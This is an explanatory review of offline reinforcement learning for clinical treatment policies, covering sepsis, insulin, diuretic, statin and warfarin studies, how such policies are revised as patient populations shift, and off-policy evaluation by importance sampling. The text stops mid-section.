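# Updating clinical treatment recommendation policies safely when patient populations shift

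## What is a learned treatment policy, and what counts as revising it?

A treatment policy is a rule that takes what clinicians know about a patient at a given moment and returns a treatment, or a set of probabilities over treatments. Hospitals have always had such rules, some written in guidelines and many more followed only out of habit. A learned treatment policy is one that software derives from records of past patients' condition, treatment and outcomes.

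Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and causes harm. When fluid alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, the patient has septic shock, for which *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality above 40%. Doctors traditionally give fluid first and vasopressors afterwards, but the right balance between them is still disputed. Doctors therefore treat similar patients differently, which gives researchers different choices to compare in the records and is one reason they study the problem.

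### Predicting an outcome and recommending a treatment

A sepsis alert or a mortality score is a prediction model. It takes in a patient's data and returns the probability of a bad outcome, but it doesn't recommend how to respond.

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains why an accurate prognosis is not enough to choose a treatment. A prognosis model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming that clinicians keep treating patients as they did in the training records. In the paper's example of advanced lung cancer, a model that uses tumour growth rate correctly forecasts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. A clinician who sees that forecast may withhold palliative radiotherapy, thinking the patient will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment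 are those it would have helped most. They die sooner, as forecast, and a new validation study would find the model as accurate as before.

A policy instead needs an estimate of what would happen to this patient under each available treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Its model finds the past patients who most resemble the current one, estimates the risk of death in hospital under each of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor for the next four hours, and recommends the combination with the lowest estimate. That last step is trivial in software, but it turns twelve predictions into a policy. Reading the estimates as effects of treatment is harder to justify because, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, the analysis must then account for every factor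 that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Clinicians also do not always follow a policy's recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues gave difficult sepsis cases to 228 US critical care physicians. Those who saw a single recommended plan chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, and a neighbouring dose combination in another 33.2%. A policy used as advice can therefore perform quite differently from the same policy followed exactly.

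### Sepsis care as a Markov decision process

Treating sepsis requires a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. Researchers usually model such a series as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

Before any of these, someone has to divide time into steps. The AI Clinician, a system from Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues' *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), used four-hour steps, and most later work copied it. Sun and Tang list thirteen sepsis studies in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025). Eleven used four-hour steps, and one of those also used one-hour steps. Four hours has no special clinical standing. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence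 Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues called the step size "quite coarse" and defended it as an initial trade-off between the data they had and the ability to model sudden changes.

The **state** is the patient information that the policy uses at one step. For the AI Clinician, a clustering algorithm sorted patients' measurements into 750 groups, and each group served as one state. Two more states, death and discharge, ended the process. Sun and Tang instead trained a neural network to compress 38 measurements per step, together with the patient's history, into a short list of numbers. In both cases, the state stands in for the patient's full physiological condition, which nobody observes. This is why Sun and Tang call their process *partially observable*.

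The **action** is the treatment during one step. The common sepsis set-up has five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations. For a four-hour step, Sun and Tang's levels come to these doses:

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
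| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

Two systems with "25 actions" each may not have any action in common. The AI Clinician's dose levels were based on quartiles of the doses clinicians had given. Its top fluid level began at about 530 mL, which falls in the second-lowest non-zero level described above.

The **transition probability** P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state *s* who receives action *a* will be in state *s′* one step later. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include any part of the patient's history that helps predict the next state. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) raises the question of whether predicting the response to a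 vasopressor requires the last dose, the cumulative dose, or every dose. The answer depends on the clinical problem, and a state that omits the needed information breaks the assumption.

The **reward** is the number that scores the result. In the set-up of Gottesman and colleagues, it is zero at every step until the last, then positive if the patient survives and negative if not. The AI Clinician used +100 and −100. Its critics wanted more weight on short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival, so they scored survival at 90 days. This choice gives the algorithm only one number to learn from for a whole chain of decisions. In diabetes, a designer can give more frequent feedback by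 rewarding every step at which blood glucose stays in range.

The **discount factor**, γ, sets how much a later reward counts. The total score of a patient's course, called the return, is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The AI Clinician uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a survival reward of 100 that arrives 72 hours (18 steps) later counts for about 83 at the first decision. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses 9 actions where others use 25, sets γ at 0.7 to emphasise immediate and short-term effects, so the same reward counts for about 0.16. Two policies trained on the same patients with these two values of γ are optimised for quite different aims.

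Given all five ingredients, an algorithm can assign a number to each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a). This number is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming the best action follows at every later step.

Q(s, a) = r + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. The algorithm starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge. The learned policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

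### Learning from records

In games and robotics, software learns such values by trial and error, adjusting them after each action according to the result. A hospital could in principle do the same. It could then easily measure how good a policy is, as Gottesman and colleagues remark, by using it on many patients and averaging the results. But early in learning, the software would have to try treatments, including harmful ones, before it had data on their effects. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, judge this risk to patients unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Only three of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had reached a prospective trial in people.

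Offline reinforcement learning uses only logged data to learn a policy for a sequence of decisions. Logged data are records of past patients' states, the treatments their clinicians chose and the outcomes that followed. They don't show what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment.

The behaviour policy is the treatment pattern that produced the logged data. It gives the probability of each treatment for a given patient state, because clinicians treat similar patients differently. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians without AI advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case. Clinicians don't record these probabilities, so analysts estimate them. Sun and Tang, for instance, find the recorded states nearest to a given one and count how often clinicians gave each treatment there. The candidate policy is the new or revised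 policy being evaluated. Evaluating it is difficult because the data come from the behaviour policy rather than the candidate.

### Kinds of revision

A revision is any change to a policy in use. The kinds below are ordered roughly from narrowest to widest, and a single release can combine several.

Refitting on newer data keeps the definitions of state, action and reward and runs the same procedure on more recent records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers both such changes made by people and those made automatically by software, which it calls "continuous learning". Refitting can change a policy a lot. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on about 26% of treatment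 choices. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to about 14%. Their state definition was deliberately crude, and a better one should produce more stable policies. Still, a hospital that refits this type of policy on a new year's records should expect some recommendations to change for reasons unrelated to the new data.

Changing a policy's inputs changes how it defines patient states. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* examines the role of heart and lung measurements in a model like the AI Clinician, and keeps the 750 states so that the two models remain comparable. Even with the same number of states, adding a measurement to the clustering can separate patients who used to share a state, so "state 412" refers to different groups of patients before and after the change. Older records may also lack the new measurement.

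Changing the reward changes what the policy is trained to achieve. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, retrained the AI Clinician with a reward that included penalties for hazardous decisions. They defined four such decisions, including giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, and giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure was already high. They gave each a 30-point penalty, a value they chose by trial and error. The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressor, and it chose a hazardous decision at 18,929 of 984,269 decision points, against 20,079 for the original. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. As Festor and colleagues note, this drop is not evidence of worse care, because the second number includes penalties that the first did not. A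 fair comparison must score both policies with the same reward. Designers are still reworking rewards; *medR* (2026) is entirely about how to engineer them for clinical policies.

Adding new actions to a policy can change its advice about the old ones. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy whose only decision was whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to the options, the excess disappeared. Extra actions also leave fewer patient records for each action. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes a separate sepsis policy with five dose levels of corticosteroid. Adding those levels to the usual 25 combinations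 of fluid and vasopressor doses would make 125 combinations to learn about from the same number of patients. Developers would first have to reconcile the corticosteroid policy's 24-hour steps with the four-hour steps used for the other drugs.

The last kind of revision, using the policy in a new group of patients, may involve no change to the software. It still counts as a revision because the evidence for the policy came from different patients. A hospital that extends a policy from its intensive care unit to its general wards, or from adults to adolescents, is making a new claim about the policy's effects.

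### Three kinds of shift

A shift is a change in the circumstances in which a policy operates, not a revision of the policy itself. The examples here come from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues. A population shift is a change in the mix of patients, as when an urban hospital acquires primary care practices in a rural area. A practice shift is a change in how clinicians treat similar patients, as when a hospital adopts new order sets, which are ready-made groups of orders for a given condition. A coding shift is a change in how staff define or record conditions, measurements or treatments without a matching change in the patients, as when a hospital moves from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international diagnosis codes, or when higher payments for sepsis lead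 staff to record it more often.

Shifts and revisions can occur separately. Festor and colleagues revised a policy because of a safety concern rather than a shift. A successful policy also causes a practice shift, because clinicians who follow its advice stop treating patients as they did in the records used to learn the policy.

### An example with two groups of patients

A small example with invented numbers shows how these quantities are related. Among patients with sepsis, 70% are low-risk and 30% are high-risk. For each patient, clinicians decide once whether to start a vasopressor early or wait.

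| | Low-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 70% | 30% |
| Survival with early vasopressor | 90% | 65% |
| Survival with waiting | 92% | 55% |
| Clinicians treat early in | 20% of cases | 50% of cases |

The state is the risk group, the action is "early" or "wait", and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The problem has only one step, so the reward needs no discounting. The bottom row gives the behaviour policy.

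Of 10,000 patients, 7,000 are low-risk and 3,000 are high-risk. Clinicians treat 1,400 of the low-risk patients early, and 1,260 of them survive. They wait with the other 5,600, and 5,152 survive. They treat 1,500 of the high-risk patients early, and 975 survive. They wait with the other 1,500, and 825 survive. In total, 8,212 patients survive, or 82.12%.

A prediction model fitted to these records would report 91.6% survival for low-risk patients and 60% for high-risk ones. Both figures are correct, but they don't show that early treatment raises survival by ten percentage points in the high-risk group and lowers it by two in the low-risk group. The obvious candidate policy based on these effects is to wait with every low-risk patient and treat every high-risk patient early. Under this policy, 6,440 low-risk and 1,950 high-risk patients would survive, 8,390 in all, or 83.9%. We can calculate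 the 178 extra survivors here because we know the true survival rates, but a hospital has to estimate them from records of patients whom its clinicians treated by a different rule.

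## Which treatment policies have been learned from patient records?

Researchers have learned treatment policies from patient data for septic shock, high blood sugar after surgery, fluid on the lungs, raised cholesterol, narrowed coronary arteries and the risk of clots. A few of these policies have been used to treat patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for example, tested an insulin policy in a proof-of-concept trial. The evidence for most of the others is retrospective. Researchers estimate how patients who received ordinary care would have fared under the policy. Audits have cast doubt on such estimates, so it is safer to treat them as reasons to test a policy than as measured benefits.

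### Sepsis

Later work followed the approach of the AI Clinician, a 2018 policy for choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues learned it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. They used policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to actions with higher estimated value. They repeated the procedure 500 times and kept the model whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. In 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses the policy would have chosen. On average, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave.

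Jeter and colleagues (2019) objected that averages over thousands of patients are a poor guide to how the policy would treat any one of them. They examined its recommendations for individual patients and criticised the four-hour time steps and the reward that comes only at the end of a stay. The hazardous recommendations that Festor and colleagues later counted suggest that Jeter and colleagues were right to examine individual recommendations.

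Much of the later work on sepsis is narrower. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when a patient already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, should also receive vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it if blood pressure stays low, but no randomised trial has settled the timing. The study, known as OVISS, used reinforcement learning to derive a policy from the records of 3,608 patients treated at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock begins, the policy either starts vasopressin or does not. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate (which tends to rise in shock) and the SOFA score, a rating of organ failure from 0 to 24.

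Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same California hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere. In the outside data, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (median 0.20 versus 0.37 µg per kg per minute). They estimated the rule's reward with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the rule would have chosen. The estimate was 31 points above the clinicians' reward (95% interval 15 to 52), though for the 628 California patients alone the interval ran from −48 to 129.

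The headline result comes from a separate analysis, in which the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high (0.73 to 0.91) when clinicians' actions agreed with the rule as when they disagreed.

That result is sensitive to choices with no obviously right answer. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. With two-hour steps, or with equal weight on each part of the reward, the results were not statistically significant. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use OVISS in *ABC'S of AI* as a worked example of how clinicians should read such studies, and they see a problem in the reward. It subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so enough small gains can outweigh a death. They also list factors missing from the analysis, such as the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had dealt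 with the source of the infection. By the OVISS study's own calculation, a missing factor that raised both the chance of agreement with the rule and the risk of death by about 46% could explain the whole association.

OVISS did better than three simple rules, one of which was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine passes 0.7 µg per kg per minute. Murray and colleagues don't consider those rules clinically relevant, since guidelines already mention starting at 0.25 to 0.5, and they suggest 0.25 as a better comparison. They also think the benefit is larger than trials would suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Those trials tested the drug, not this rule for timing it, so both results could be right, but the gap is a reason to suspect that differences between patients explain part of OVISS's apparent benefit (0.81). *Protocol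 and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomised trial, VASSPR, that compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4. The trial will provide evidence on early versus late treatment, but neither arm follows the OVISS rule.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, studied steroids, which reduce inflammation but may also weaken the body's response to the infection. Their policy chooses a dose each day for up to a week, ranging from zero to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. They trained it on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and validated it on 372 from eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals. They used conservative Q-learning, which lowers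 the estimated value of actions that clinicians rarely took, so that the policy does not favor treatments with little data behind them.

Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward under a fixed policy, estimated a value of 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for clinicians in MIMIC-IV, and 1.82 and 1.71 in eICU. The policy used steroids less often than clinicians did. The difference was clearest on the first day in eICU, when the policy recommended steroids for 21.5% of patients and clinicians gave them to 46.5%.

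The values are hard to reconcile with the stated reward. Survival earns 1 and death −1. A variant of the reward adds up to 0.10 a day for an improving SOFA score and up to 0.05 a day for a fall in high blood sugar. These additions depend on change, so a patient who starts at the median SOFA score of 6 and recovers steadily to zero gains about 0.15 in total. A patient with the median blood sugar gains nothing for blood sugar because it is not high. The best possible total for a typical patient is therefore about 1.15, yet the clinicians, 39% of whose patients died, scored 1.84. Either the values are on a different scale from the one described or the fitted model overestimates them, and in both cases readers cannot convert a difference of 0.10 into lives saved.

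Zhang and colleagues also excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment. This is a problem because their policy differs from clinicians mainly by withholding steroids, and it was trained without the patients whose clinicians withheld them throughout.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) returned to the AI Clinician's original decision about fluid and vasopressor doses. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to read a patient's measurements as text and imitate the doses clinicians chose. At each step, the system draws eight suggestions from this model. A separate numerical model, trained on survival, makes two estimates of each suggestion's value. It discards suggestions whose estimates differ too much, then picks the remaining one with the highest estimated value. Another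 language model writes an explanation after the dose is fixed, so persuasive wording cannot affect the choice.

Pei and colleagues trained the system on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 500. On a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as −1, it scored 0.214 higher than the clinicians (interval 0.091 to 0.300). Pei and colleagues say that these values are not changes in mortality. Each death averted adds 2 points, so if the difference did reflect mortality, it would mean, discounting aside, about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where 15 per 100 died. At a Beijing hospital with 571 patients, they refitted the numerical parts locally and limited the decision to five vasopressor levels. The difference there fell to 0.058, and its interval included zero.

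Two of the study's comparisons are more informative than its main result. When a numerical model that imitates clinicians replaced the language model, the selection step still raised the estimated value, so the gain does not depend on language. The study also tested a neural-network policy in the style of the AI Clinician on the same 500 patients. A doubly robust estimate, which combines a fitted outcome model with importance weights, put this policy far below the clinicians (−0.517 against 0.667, with a very wide interval), while fitted Q-evaluation put it above them (0.646 against 0.567).

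### Insulin after heart surgery

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a policy that sets an hourly insulin dose on the first day after heart surgery to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Because too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, GLUCOSE combines conservative Q-learning with a distributional method, which learns the range of likely results for each dose rather than only the average.

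The policy was trained on 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV, tested on 920 more and validated on 649 from eICU. In the internal test, its return estimated by fitted Q-evaluation was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. In eICU, the estimates were −0.63 for the policy and −1.02 for clinicians, so its estimated advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39.

The way Desman and colleagues chose their model may explain part of that drop. They trained 200 models and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on the 920 test patients. A model chosen this way usually owes some of its score to luck with those particular patients, so the eICU result is the better guide. But they had to exclude 4,838 eICU patients, more than seven for each one they kept, because the records did not give exact doses of insulin or of drugs that support the circulation. A hospital with similar gaps in its records could run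 the policy but be unable to check its value on most of its own patients.

Desman and colleagues also compared GLUCOSE with two endocrinologists, who set reference doses for 20 patients and could see each patient's later glucose readings. GLUCOSE's doses differed from the reference by an average of 0.9 units for the internal patients, while the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97. For the eICU patients, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. The policy differed most from clinicians at glucose levels of about 140 mg/dL, where clinicians in the internal test gave an average of 5.9 units and the policy recommended 1.8. These results make it less likely that the policy recommends absurd doses, but they do not show how patients' glucose would have responded to the lower doses.

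### Loop diuretics, tested on a later year

Validation on eICU records tests a policy in other hospitals, but the records date from 2014 and 2015 and are older than much of the data used to learn these policies. To find out whether a policy still works, a hospital needs to test it on patients treated after those in the training data.

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) learned a policy for deciding each day, for up to eight days, whether to give a patient a loop diuretic. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which relieves breathlessness from fluid on the lungs, and doctors differ over when to start and stop them. The study used 36,570 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine of adults who needed oxygen on their first day. Lee and colleagues learned the policy from the 29,765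 admissions between 2015 and 2018 and tested it on the 6,805 in 2019.

In one study, researchers sorted patients' daily records into 60 states. While learning a treatment policy, they used two safeguards, one against actions that clinicians were unlikely to take and one against parts of the data with high uncertainty. In 36 states, no choice appeared to affect survival much, so the policy left the decision to clinicians. In 22, it recommended what most clinicians did. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians gave about a third of the time.

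Weighted importance sampling on the 2019 patients gave an estimated mortality of 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under clinicians. The interval for this difference of half a percentage point ran from just below zero to about 1.1 points. The abstract reports a larger fall, from 3.8% to 2.2%, which applies only to the 2,152 hospitalisations that passed through one of the two disputed states. Each estimate amounts to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all of the policy's apparent benefit comes from that group. Patients in these states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest as a reason clinicians held back. If the clinicians were also responding to something missing from the records, the benefit could be much smaller.

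As a further check, Lee and colleagues used clinicians' habits from 2015 to 2018 to estimate mortality among the 2019 patients. The estimate was 6.2%, the same as the actual figure. A large gap would have meant either that practice had changed or that the 60 states did not capture it. The 2019 patients differed somewhat from the earlier ones, whose mortality was 5.2%. But 2019 was the last year before Covid-19, so the policy was tested only against an ordinary amount of change.

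Lee and colleagues also tried removing the rule that defers to clinicians when the choice matters little. Without that rule, too little of the treatment in the validation records matched any version of the policy for them to estimate its value reliably. A policy that differs from clinicians' decisions in only a few places is less ambitious but much easier to check, and this would also be true each time someone revised it.

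### Policies for chronic disease

Coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, takes years to show whether a treatment was the right one, whereas outcomes in intensive care are usually known within days or weeks. In *Personalized decision making for coronary artery disease treatment using offline reinforcement learning*, Ghasemi, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) studied 41,328 patients whose angiograms had confirmed the disease. They used conservative Q-learning to learn policies for choosing between widening the artery through a catheter, bypassing it surgically, and relying on medicines. They then estimated how well the policies would perform, using weighted importance sampling on past patients. The best policy's expected reward, based on major cardiovascular events, was up to 32% higher than the physicians'.

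Their data come from an Alberta registry that has run since 1995, according to the University of Calgary's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enable Precision Coronary Artery Disease Patient Care*. The registry's age allows long follow-up, but only of patients who received the treatments of their day. An analyst who wants five-year outcomes at the end of 2026 must use patients treated by the end of 2021. A later study, described in EMJ's *Reinforcement Learning Improves Coronary Artery Disease Decisions*, also found differences in treatment between hospitals and between men and women. Adapting a policy with 10% of a new group's data reduced the loss in performance when the policy was applied to that group.

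One way to avoid the wait is to reward a measurement that changes sooner. *Personalizing cholesterol treatment recommendations for primary cardiovascular disease prevention* (2022) does this for statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. It used data from 50,576 adults in Northern California with no previous cardiovascular disease or statin use. The method is simpler than reinforcement learning because it makes a single decision. It finds past patients who resemble the new one and compares four choices: no statin, or one of low, moderate or high intensity. It then recommends the choice that was associated with the greatest percentage fall in LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, after one year. For the 8,383 patients in the test set, it recommended high intensity to 52%, moderate to 44% and low to 4%, which adds up to a statin for everybody. This is as expected, because the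 reward includes only cholesterol and leaves out side effects and the patient's risk of a heart attack.

Cholesterol after a year also depends on whether patients kept taking the drug. In intensive care a nurse gives each dose, so the recorded treatment is usually the one the patient received, but a statin prescription shows only what a doctor intended. Nearly half of patients stop taking statins within a year, according to *An electronic health record based model predicts statin adherence* (Lucas, Bazemore and colleagues, 2017). A high-intensity statin that many patients stop taking can therefore appear less effective in the records than it is when taken. This weaker effect may even be the right one to measure for a prescribing policy, provided that future patients stop at the same rate.

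The 2025 review *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* describes a model by Chi and colleagues that chose the type and dose of statin for 38,214 patients with a recent cardiovascular event, to reduce side effects and non-adherence. The rate of stopping statins was 55% under the model's plan and 61% under standard practice.

An intensive care unit records vital signs around the clock, whereas a patient with high cholesterol may go many months without a blood test. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (2026) points out that both the disease and the body's handling of a drug can drift during that time. *Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering* (2026) found that clinicians often missed chances to monitor cholesterol after a heart attack, and that Black and female patients were among those less likely to have it measured or treated to target. When a policy's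 reward is a cholesterol reading, patients without a reading contribute nothing to that reward.

Warfarin prevents clots, but too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of stroke and too high a dose causes bleeding. Doctors therefore adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, usually aiming for 2 to 3. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024) learned a dosing policy from 22,502 patients in the warfarin groups of three randomised trials and validated it on 5,730 in a fourth. They used a semi-Markov decision process, which handles irregular visits by letting the time between decisions vary. Their learning method, batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts the policy to doses that clinicians plausibly gave.

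Petch and colleagues compared treatment centres instead of individual patients. For each 10% increase in a centre's agreement with the policy, patients spent about 6.8% more time in the target range, and the rate of stroke, other clots or major bleeding was 11% lower. The corresponding figures for a conventional rule-based dosing algorithm were almost as good, at 6.1% and 10%. The patients were in randomised trials, but their warfarin doses were not randomised, so this comparison is as retrospective as the others. Centres that dose warfarin well may also provide better care in other ways, which could explain some of the difference in outcomes.

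The four trials also show how quickly the choice of drugs can change. They compared warfarin with edoxaban, apixaban, rivaroxaban and dabigatran, which many patients now take instead. The warfarin policy has no action for switching to one of these drugs. Cholesterol treatment has also changed. The 2026 US guideline, summarised in Consultant360's *Guideline Update*, brings back numerical targets for LDL cholesterol and names ezetimibe, bempedoic acid and PCSK9 inhibitors as additions when a statin is not enough. A policy with four statin choices cannot recommend any of these additional drugs, and it will take at least a year to collect one-year results for patients treated under the new targets.

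### Repeating the evidence after a revision

Each of these estimates applies to only one version of a policy. If the developers of OVISS changed its reward, the new rule would agree with clinicians in different hours, and the odds ratio of 0.81 would no longer apply. After any revision, developers would need to re-estimate how clinicians currently treat patients, then evaluate the revised policy on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

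| Policy | A likely revision | What its developers would need to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Refit on newer admissions | The sorting into 750 states, the choice among 500 models, validation in other hospitals, and a review of individual patients whose advice has changed |
| OVISS (Kalimouttou and colleagues) | New reward or time step | Training, both mortality and reward comparisons, and the tests against simple rules, with thresholds closer to current practice |
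| Glucocorticoids (Zhang and colleagues) | Include patients who never received steroids | Selection of the 17 input variables, training, and valuation in both databases on a scale that matches the reward |
| Language-model policy (Pei and colleagues) | Replace the language model | Fine-tuning on clinicians' doses and valuation at both hospitals; the numerical model that selects the dose could stay |
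| GLUCOSE (Desman and colleagues) | Extend beyond the first day | Training on data that include meals, model choice on patients separate from the test group, outside validation and specialist review |
| Loop diuretics (Lee and colleagues) | Add admissions after 2019 | The definition of the states, the list of states in which clinicians decide, and a test on a year later than all the training data |
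| Coronary disease (Ghasemi and colleagues) | Move to a new hospital | Adaptation to local patients and valuation on their outcomes, after long enough follow-up |
| Statins (*Personalizing cholesterol treatment recommendations for primary cardiovascular disease prevention*) | Add newer drugs | The search for similar patients, once enough people have taken each new drug for a year |
| Warfarin (Petch and colleagues) | Use in ordinary clinics | Validation outside trials, on strokes and bleeding as well as INR, against a conventional dosing algorithm |

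Test data also become less useful once a team has used them to choose a policy. Lee and colleagues could test their policy fairly on the 2019 admissions because they had not used those admissions to build it. If they now used the same admissions to choose between two revisions, the chosen revision's score would be too high, for the same reason that GLUCOSE's internal score probably was. They would need another year of admissions to evaluate that revision. For the coronary policy, collecting outcomes from a new group of patients would take several years, and some of the treatments being compared may have changed by then.

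## How is a policy valued without being tried on patients?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a candidate policy, using records produced under a different policy. Comparing raw survival rates can mislead, as the two-group sepsis example shows. Suppose the candidate policy is "always treat early". Clinicians gave 2,900 of the 10,000 patients an early vasopressor, and 77.1% of them survived. They waited with the other 7,100, and 84.2% survived. But under the true survival rates, 82.5% of all patients would survive if everyone were treated early, and 80.9% if everyone waited. The raw comparison reverses the order because clinicians treated high-risk patients early more often, so these patients make up 52% of those treated early but 30% of the whole group. Risk is a confounder here because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

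### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling corrects the mix by counting some patients more than once. Clinicians treated 1,400 of the 7,000 low-risk patients early, so each of the 1,400 counts five times. They treated half of the high-risk patients early, so each of those counts twice. Patients they did not treat early get a weight of zero, because their outcomes don't show what early treatment does.

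| | Patients | Survivors | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, early | 1,400 | 1,260 | 5 | 7,000 | 6,300 |
| Low-risk, waited | 5,600 | 5,152 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk, early | 1,500 | 975 | 2 | 3,000 | 1,950 |
| High-risk, waited | 1,500 | 825 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted survivors come to 8,250 out of 10,000, or 82.5%, which is the true figure.

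In general, the importance weight is the candidate's probability of the recorded action, π(a | s), divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it, μ(a | s). Dividing by μ cancels the clinicians' preferences:

Σ μ(a | s) × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × r(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) × r(s, a)

The sum is over actions. The left side is the average weighted reward in the records, and the right side is the average reward under the candidate policy.

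When a patient's course has several decisions, the weights multiply. If wᵢ is the product of all the weights for patient *i*, and Gᵢ is that patient's return, the **importance sampling** estimate for *n* patients is

V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

The **weighted** form divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The two formulas agree in the table because the weights add up to exactly 10,000, which they usually won't in a real sample. If clinicians had by chance treated 1,500 low-risk patients early instead of 1,400, with the same survival rate, the unweighted formula would give 87.0% and the weighted one 82.9%. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) explains that the unweighted estimate is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample, while the weighted estimate varies less but has a bias that disappears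 as the number of records grows.

The **per-decision** form uses the fact that a later treatment can't affect an earlier reward. It multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step:

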